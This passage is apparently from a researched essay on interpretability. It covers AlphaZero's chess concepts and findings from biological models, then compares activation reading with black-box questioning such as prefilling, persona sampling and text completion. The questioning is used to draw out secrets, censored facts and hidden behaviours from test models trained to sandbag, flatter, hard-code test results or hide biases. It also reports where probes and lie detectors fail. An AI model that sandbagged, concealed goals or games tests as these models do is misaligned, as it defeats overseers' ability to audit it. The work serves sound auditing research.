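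#### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were.

All four improved. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

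In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. In the main continuation, White later sacrifices the queen for a lasting advantage, and the sacrifice would lose without the earlier weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards. The grandmaster seems to have learned the concept from examples, even though Schut and colleagues struggled to describe it precisely.

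The study is small, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have encouraged players to look for surprising moves in general. The student programs had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none, so it is unclear how much the grandmasters learned about particular concepts and how much they just got used to AlphaZero's style.

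Chess had a clear goal, a search that records rejected plans and their estimated values, and a large collection of expert games to represent what people know. A language model answering an open question usually has no set of rejected answers with reliable scores. It also learned from human writing, so there is no separate body of machine work to compare with human work.

### Findings from scientific models

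Researchers can also check what they find inside a scientific model against new data. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the phenomenon the model predicts. The model may predict well through a mechanism that differs from the process that produced its training data, so these hypotheses have to be tested with experiments or new measurements.

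The best-documented recent case is about detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, released mostly by dying cells. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente, learned from DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a classifier on the model's activations for blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

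In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire investigated what the classifier relied on. Linear and other lightweight probes showed that Pleiades represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had explored it systematically for Alzheimer's.

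To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. Goodfire kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful in the training data. It then fitted a simple logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used by the simple classifier | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
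|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The final classifier detected Parkinson's disease no better than chance (AUC 0.51), so it does not seem to respond to brain disease in general.

The result is promising, but the intervals are wide and overlap considerably. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how laboratories collected the samples rather than the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The company's more modest description, a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first, fits the evidence better. Someone could have tested fragment length without examining the model's internals, but would have had less reason to choose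 it.

Biologists' knowledge guided the work throughout. Prima Mente had restricted the data to regions where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Goodfire chose fragment lengths using both a curve in the activations and what biologists know about how DNA wraps around proteins. The DNA wound around one cluster of proteins, plus the stretch linking it to the next, is typically 167 base pairs long, and the curve had a distinctive shape at that length. If researchers found a feature in a language model that seemed to represent a user's intentions, they would have no such known number to compare it with and no separate group of patients in which to test it.

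#### Mixed results in other models

Independent tests can also show where an interpretation of a feature fails. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of Evo 2, a model of genomes. One feature responded to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The benchmark *LAMBDA* tested this feature on other genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some, but in others its signal was noisy or it responded in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature did quite well given that nobody trained it to find prophages, but its label is only partly accurate.

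In a model of nanobodies, small antibody fragments useful in medicine, features linked to heat resistance matched known causes such as certain chemical bonds. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that the features also pointed to parts of the molecule that nobody had linked to stability. The matches with known causes make these new candidates more credible, but only an experiment can confirm them.

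*From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes mixed results across this field, with more success in protein models than in single-cell models. It also argues that interpretability explains the model, not the world. This is a serious problem for a biologist who wants to know what causes a disease, but it matters less to an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on, even if the model is wrong.

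### Automating the search for structure

Critics object that this approach cannot scale. Several teams took years to work out Othello, and a language model deals with thousands of subjects, most with less clear rules than a game. Supporters mainly reply that software can do much of the searching.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automated the search for neurons in Othello-GPT, the individual units inside a layer, that follow rules about the board. The examples in biology are much larger. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a protein model with 16,384 features, all labelled by GPT-5 agents. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) extracted 96,892 connections from two models of single cells and compared them with known biology. It found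 1,142 pairs of biological topics connected in both models.

Software can also propose and reject hypotheses. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes an automated search through 141 hypotheses about structure in biological models. The search compared each one with a null model, which shows what would appear by chance, and repeated the tests on three kinds of tissue and with separate groups of genes. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) used a similar search to screen dozens of candidates against standards fixed in advance. It found a structure in a single-cell model that corresponds to blood cell development, and turned that structure into an algorithm that people can use separately from the model.

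These searches are good evidence that people don't need to find every structure by hand, but they still rely on existing knowledge of the domain to reject bad candidates. Researchers can check the results of a search through a single-cell model against known cell types, but they have no such reference when searching for a language model's hidden goals. Automated labels also need checking, since an agent can give a feature a plausible but wrong label.

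The most ambitious reply is that language models have enough readable structure of their own. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make this impossible. If Cammarata is right, agents could study a model's own parts in any subject without first receiving a list of variables. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents write descriptions of neurons and tested, among other things, whether the descriptions predict when the neurons activate.

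This check works in any subject, since researchers can always measure a neuron's activity. It is weaker than the checks in Othello because a good prediction shows only that the description fits the neuron, and there are no rules for working out what the model as a whole should believe.

Chess and biology could still be useful domains for practising these methods. AISI's *Interpretability*, a list of research priorities, includes testing them on superhuman chess programs and biological models, because future AI systems may use concepts that people find alien. It also includes the question of whether agents that audit a model's behaviour could become "interpretability agents" that locate and diagnose the causes of unusual behaviour.

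## Whether internal access beats careful questioning

Sceptics of reading internals argue that if a model can use a piece of knowledge, an investigator can usually get the model to state it by simpler methods. A language model already has the ability to put its knowledge into words. Training it to keep a secret mostly teaches it to refuse in the situations the training covered, typically an ordinary chat where a user asks for the secret. An investigator who changes the situation may get the answer without labelled examples, a second model or access to the weights.

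If the sceptics are right, internal methods have to beat strong questioning to be worth the trouble. Beating a bare question proves little, because researchers train their test models specifically to withstand it. Investigators have several stronger methods:

- In adversarial prompting, they look for wording that tricks or pressures the model into revealing something.
- In prefilling, they write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue from there.
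- In user persona sampling, they have the model write the user's next message, since its training in secrecy may apply only to its own replies.
- In text completion, they drop the chat format and have the model continue a document.
- In few-shot prompting, they fill the conversation with earlier exchanges, such as truthful answers to unrelated questions.

These are all black-box methods, although not every public service allows prefilling. They are useful when a model withholds what it knows, but they help much less when its answers reflect the mistakes of the people who trained it, a problem covered in a later section.

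### Reading a secret word

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes an early comparison that used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, trained to play the party game Taboo. Each copy had a secret word, such as "smile", and gave hints about it without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word appeared nowhere in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

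Cywiński and colleagues tried two ways of reading the word from activations. The first, the logit lens, relies on the step that ends a model's computation. After the last layer, a model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step early, to an activation h from a middle layer:

p = softmax(U · norm(h)),

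where norm does the rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is roughly what the model would say next if it stopped at that layer. In the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" peaked between about layers 30 and 37 and then fell away. The peaks often came at predictable words such as "a" and "the".

To turn this into a guess, the researchers averaged each word's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply and discarded any word the model had said. In an invented example with a three-token reply, "smile" has probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.3, for an average of 0.3, while "face" averages 0.4. If the reply contains "face", that word is discarded and "smile" is the guess.

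The second method used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Goodfire applied to its Alzheimer's classifier. In its simplest form it computes

f = ReLU(W · h + b) and ĥ = D · f + c,

where f is a long list of feature strengths, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the constants b and c to make |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) small. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second, whose weight is λ, penalises the use of many features at once, which encourages each one to stand for something recognisable. Cywiński and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features, picked those that were strongest on average over a reply, and matched each to a word.

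The table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten attempts.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Adversarial prompting | 17.5% |
| Prefilling with no conversation before it | 15% |
| Prefilling after three rounds of the game | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per reply | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per reply | 75% |
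| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per reply | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per reply | 55% |

With one guess per reply, both internal methods beat the simpler kinds of questioning but did clearly worse than the better ones. The logit lens matched prefilling only when it had five times as many guesses. Cywiński and colleagues play down the 95% because a model with a hidden objective would not give hints about it. That's fair, but the game also suited the logit lens, which can only produce single tokens, because every secret was a single token.

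### Three kinds of secret

A larger study by many of the same researchers put the methods in the hands of an auditor. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used three kinds of test model, on which Karvonen and colleagues later tried their oracles:

- A Taboo model, again based on Gemma 2 9B, knew a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "cloud").
- A Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that arrived in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. It never revealed what the instruction meant.
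- Another copy of Gemma answered questions about matters such as health in ways that suited a user of one gender, while denying that it knew the user's gender.

The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. In the simplest condition it received only a prompt and the model's reply. In the others it also received the output of an elicitation method, so any improvement was due to that method.

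Cywiński and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder more selectively this time, multiplying each feature's average strength by log(1/d), where d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. This favours features that are rare in general but strong in the reply. For example, a feature with an average strength of 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 18, while a feature with a strength of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 3.5.

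They also tried adding random noise to the activations, because it might disrupt the concealment more than the knowledge. This helped only a little, mainly by making the text less coherent, which sometimes revealed a clue such as an emoji associated with one gender.

On ordinary requests, internal methods helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of information from the original, unmodified models gave almost no help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping training. But when the prompts demanded the secret, prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of model, much more often than the internal methods.

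In the first version of the study, methods that use internals worked best on the remaining kind, the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues then realised that the training had made the secret word unrealistically easy to read from the activations. In the revised version, black-box methods work best in all three settings, but every method largely fails on the revised Taboo models, so the ranking there is weak evidence that black-box methods are better.

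#### When the secret is inactive

Internal methods did worse when prompts directly demanded the secret, because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it. The Taboo model has to represent gold to give a hint about it, but it only has to recognise a forbidden question to decline to answer. Cywiński and colleagues found the secret in the activations on only a fraction of the direct prompts.

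Reading activations therefore doesn't remove the need for good questions. An investigator who wants to read a secret should ask for something the model can't do well without using that secret, and demanding the secret itself may be one of the worst choices. This is less of a problem with prefilling, because a model has to retrieve its secret to finish a sentence about it.

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation with a person or a capable language model might reveal their models' secrets, which makes it hard to show that special methods are necessary. They tuned both kinds of method on separate validation prompts, so neither had an obvious advantage from tuning.

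### Secrets that researchers did not plant

Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which gives researchers a more natural test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on such topics. They checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model's answers. The Qwen models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

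Text completion, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects worked best. Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model, raising the share of facts it revealed across ten replies to each question from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned a censored topic, so the facts must already have been in the model. Sparse autoencoders produced so little that Casademunt and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. Most of the autoencoder features just reflected the words in the text.

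Some of these methods may work by disrupting the concealment rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the conversation with random chat helped even when the chat had nothing to do with truthfulness, and so did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. But user persona sampling, which had been very effective on the planted secrets, made the Qwen models less honest, and an auditor who relied on a single questioning method could easily have chosen this one.

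Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison between questioning and internal access, because it is a white-box method that doesn't require reading activations. For an auditor negotiating with a company, permission to fine-tune may be more useful than permission to read activations.

The choice of questions also favoured questioning over white-box methods. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to those that they always refused. They expect that another white-box method, erasing the direction in the activations that produces refusals, would easily have won on questions that were always refused. Text completion and few-shot prompting also worked well on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The researchers did not try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size.

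### Asking a model whether it lied

Investigators may only need to know whether a particular answer is false, and asking the model directly works surprisingly well for this too. Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own replies as if another model had written them and asked them to judge the replies' accuracy. The models did this almost as well as the uncensored model. The researchers also trained linear probes on pairs of identical statements about unrelated subjects, which differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or false information. The probes were about as accurate as the smaller model's own verdicts and somewhat less accurate than the larger model's.

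The framing of the question affected the results a good deal. When the investigators asked the smaller model to confess to inaccuracies in its last reply, it confessed more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

Anthropic researchers got similar results in 2025 when they compared honesty and lie-detection methods in five settings where models said things they apparently believed were false. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that work, general honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking models to classify their own statements detected lies with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88. Another review, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, notes that fine-tuning and prompting did better than probes and steering, but that no method looked like a real success.

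Since then, more elaborate detectors have not clearly outperformed a good prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that language models fine-tuned to detect lies often generalised badly. In those cases they barely did better than models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them. Probes also generalised badly in a lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*. All five linear probes gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, rating honest statements as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A separate judge model had an advantage because it could use its own knowledge and the context of the conversation.

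These results may overstate how well questioning works if the test models were never really lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many existing test models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both successful and failed detection hard to interpret. A model that will identify its own falsehoods when someone presents them as another model's work isn't making much effort to deceive. A model with a consistent plan to mislead its overseers would presumably lie about those falsehoods too.

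### The sandbagging game

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team has to find it. This tests whether investigators can use a method when they don't know the answer, which is harder than explaining afterwards how the method could have worked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at AISI and its partners gave five models to a blue team of three or four people. Some of the models deliberately did badly on tests.

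Two of the models sandbagged. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless the prompt contained a password. Oak did the same, but only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, and another switched languages while reasoning. The third was the smaller Llama padded with layers that did nothing, which made it seem weak for its size.

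In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, a sandbagger, should be deployed. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the mistakes of a real weaker model. Prompts meant to improve performance sometimes helped the harmless models more than they helped Cedar.

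The blue team's probes were right about Cedar. They were trained to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest character, and they gave Cedar clearly raised scores across many tasks. But the double negatives also set off the probes, and the probes for Oak failed a basic check, because the deception scores did not rise when the blue team told Oak to do badly. The team didn't trust the probes enough to let them outweigh its other evidence.

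In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test raised its scores sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team also correctly judged one model harmless, but it lost confidence in its correct suspicion of Oak and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try the method on hacking challenges, where Taylor and colleagues later found it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

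The rules favoured the white-box detectors, because the red team could train its models against the kinds of black-box check it expected but not against white-box detectors. It could only guess at behaviours that might confuse a probe, as it did successfully with the double negatives. The game therefore shows how probes might perform if developers keep them out of training, and isn't a clear win for internal access. It may also understate what questioning can do, because the red team trained the sandbagging in directly, whereas a real model that decided to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning.

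### A benchmark with 56 models

One game with five models is limited evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human team with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Every model then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

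The agent could always chat with the model and change its instructions. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, used unaided | 34.5% to 35.0% |
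| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. Without it, the questioning methods gave no benefit, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have used text completion, it never tried it.

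The white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, Activation Oracles and two kinds of steering. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by nearly four percentage points. No tool, including the best questioning tools, added more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

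Tools can mislead an agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases the agent missed the meaning of a good clue. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

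Sheshadri and colleagues worked hard on both kinds of tool and filtered out much of the noise from the white-box ones. But the agent could give the helper model a hint about what to explore, whereas the logit lens, autoencoder and oracle tools always read activations from the same 50 general prompts. A bias that appears only in discussions of particular legislation may be inactive on these prompts, just as the word "gold" may be inactive during a refusal. White-box tools might do better if the agent could choose the prompts.

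Steering may also work better than the table suggests. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* gives an example in which a different steering method made an AuditBench model reveal its hidden behaviour. A single transcript can't establish a success rate, but it is a reason not to treat 22.3% as the most steering can achieve.

### Where internals add most

Questioning works better than internal access in most of these comparisons, but nearly all of them involve small or medium-sized models with narrow secrets. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits and that reading internal representations is more promising. The team also accepts that lie detectors are not yet ready for use in training. The results so far suggest that the argument for using internals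 is strongest in a few situations.

One case is confident concealment. Black-box detectors often depend on some awkwardness in the answer, such as low confidence. Dingeto's detector kept its accuracy on confident lies, while the black-box detectors did not. Cedar is a similar case, since its text contained nothing suspicious.

Access to internals also helps when there is no honest answer to compare with. The Qwen models sometimes tell the truth, so a questioner can detect their false answers by sampling repeatedly. If a model gives the same false answer every time, repeated sampling only makes it look more reliable. Comparing a model's performance before and after a new prompt has a related weakness as a test for sandbagging, because nobody knows how much an honest model would have improved.

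Using internals can also take fewer resources than questioning, although sceptics claim the opposite. A trained probe can score every reply with very little computation, while asking a model to judge its own work often means generating a long second answer. A company that monitors millions of conversations might therefore accept a somewhat less accurate probe and question the model only about the replies that the probe flags.

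Internal evidence can also help check what questioning turns up. Prefilling forces a model to finish a sentence, and a model with no secret will finish it too, so its answer alone isn't evidence of one. A sensible control is to run the same method on the original model, as Cywiński and colleagues did with their internal methods. If the suspected secret also appears in the model's activations during related work, but not in the original's, the investigator has much better grounds for believing the secret is real.

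Internals can also suggest what to ask. One of the AuditBench models was biased against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. But prefilling and text completion with the helper model each succeeded in 15, and oracles in 14, so the autoencoder was useful but not necessary. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped reveal this. User persona sampling with the helper produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the two versions with weaker training against confession.

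Combining methods has worked in several studies. Dingeto got the best scores on password-locked models by using internal and black-box evidence together, and the agents that won with Natural Language Autoencoders did so by questioning the model as well as reading the autoencoders' descriptions. Prefilling worked better on the original Taboo models when Cywiński and colleagues also asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English word. Adding noise to the activations could help further, although noise alone had achieved little.

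Investigators still have to decide what to believe when the methods disagree. In the sandbagging game, the blue team's probe correctly pointed to Cedar, but its prompting results pointed elsewhere, and the team followed the prompting results. Taylor and colleagues think the team could have become more confident in the probe, though not certain, by looking more closely at which words set it off.

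## Whether the reading is the model's own belief

A probe can answer every test question correctly while reading the model's representation of someone else's opinion instead of the model's own belief. A model can more easily predict text by people who disagree if it represents what its user thinks, what experts say and which answer a questioner expects. These usually match the truth on questions that researchers can check, so a probe that has learned any of them looks like a truth probe.

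### Any yes-or-no property passes the consistency test

The label-free method CCS looks for a probe whose probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Burns and colleagues expected that truth would meet this requirement and that hardly anything else in a model would. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind refuted this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

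Take any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and suppose that a probe gives p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. Substituting these into the quantity that CCS minimises gives

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = (h − h)² + 0 = 0.

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. No probe can score below zero, so this one is optimal under CCS. Yet it outputs "yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and "no" for "Is Paris in France?"

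A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It uses a corrected second term in the score, which Farquhar and colleagues introduce because the original gives better scores to low probabilities than to high ones. With this correction, reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions, by replacing each probability with 1 minus itself, leaves its score unchanged. For example, a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, both miss 1 by 0.1, and both pairs score 0.02. So for every possible pattern of errors, there is a probe that makes those errors and scores the same as a probe that has found the truth.

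The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can pick up only properties that the model's activations represent linearly, and truth might be the most prominent of these. But then CCS would work because of that prominence rather than the consistency requirement.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS by giving film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and looking for a direction in its activations that separated positive reviews from negative ones. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the extra words, the accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50%, which is chance. The other two methods mostly sorted the reviews by the inserted word. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, did the same,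 and some identified the word every time. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the right answer.

The next experiment used a more realistic distraction, an opinion, which many real datasets contain. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. With a model that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the methods predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

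The prompt can also imply an opinion without stating it. Farquhar and colleagues showed Chinchilla a few examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, identified the topics of short texts correctly but always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other label-free methods were mostly right. The CCS probes did well on the other topics, so testing them only on those would not have revealed this problem.

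These experiments do not quite show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film review experiment, the words "positive" and "negative" appear both in Alice's opinion and in the answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might only detect whether the two words match. Such a probe would still not be detecting the model's own belief.

Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions. Stricter consistency requirements may not rule out these other beliefs, because an imagined person's beliefs are about as consistent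 as anyone else's.

### Properties that coincide with the truth

Training a probe on labeled statements keeps it from tracking a feature unrelated to truth, such as the presence of the word "banana", but doesn't ensure that it tracks the model's beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific statements but only 37% to 41% accurate on the same kind of statements with "not" added. Adding the original scientific statements, and negated statements about companies, to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains probes without labels, did no better than 57% on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Most of its probes had learned which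 of the two contained "not", even though CCS subtracts each group's average activation to hide that difference.

Later probes handle "not" much better, but Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection applies to them too. Researchers can label only settled and unambiguous statements. The true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe for any of these properties would do well. Researchers could separate truth from common belief by adding true statements that few people believe, but it is hard to label enough of them with confidence. If the labels contain a popular misconception, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth, as an evaluation simulator would.

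Checking for consistency can't distinguish these properties either. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P add up to 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the negation rule as well as "true" does.

Levinstein and Herrmann also describe how a probe could be accurate without reading the model's beliefs. If your uncle's stock market tips are always wrong, you can make excellent forecasts by reversing them. Your forecasts depend entirely on what he tells you, but they are not his beliefs, and he still buys shares based on his own. Similarly, a probe can combine information in the activations into a judgement that the model never makes.

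### Four standards for calling something a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the reading should usually be right about things the model ought to know. Researchers can test this on settled facts, but not on questions such as whether people have free will.
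- Coherence: the reading should respect logic and should not change when the wording does. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.
- Uniformity: one way of reading should work for every subject. The test is to fit a probe on one subject, such as cities, and use it on another, such as plants. If truth lies along the same line for both but points in opposite directions, the representation fails.
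- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it decides what to output. To test this, researchers change the representation and see whether the model behaves as though it had acquired a false belief. If they push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead.

Uniformity matters partly for practical reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth in a different way for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe fitted to such a model on known facts would be of little help with unknown ones. They found weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, where the best direction for plain statements about cities differed from the best direction for negated ones.

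A representation of what experts think could meet the first three standards quite well, because expert opinion is mostly accurate and fairly coherent, and it covers many subjects. Telling it apart from the model's own belief therefore depends mostly on the fourth standard, which is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as a truthful one, although the two behave very differently. Researchers can't predict how a false belief would change a model's behaviour without some idea of what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to give the expected answer also uses its representation of that answer, so the representation would pass a simple test of use.

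Researchers can make progress by building test models whose beliefs they can establish independently. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden beliefs that appeared in their chains of thought and carried over to new tasks. They compared four lie detectors: two probes, a classifier that used output probabilities, and a language model that read the chain of thought. When they told 31 open models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The chain-of-thought reader still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were readable in the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

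### Beliefs, goals and suppositions

A probe may correctly identify what a model represents without showing whether the model believes it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a proposition, such as "it is hot outside", from the attitude someone takes toward it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a model's activations does not show whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition does not show whether it is a goal or just something the model thinks has happened.

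Philosophers mainly judge what an internal state represents by what information it carries (what it correlates with) or by how the system uses it. Chalmers points out that probes depend on correlation, while changing activations tests use. In the Othello experiments, a probe found the disc on a square, and editing the model's representation of that disc changed which moves the model made. Together these results make a stronger case than either alone, but only for a belief-like state. To train a probe for goals in the same way, researchers would need independent information about which goals a model has.

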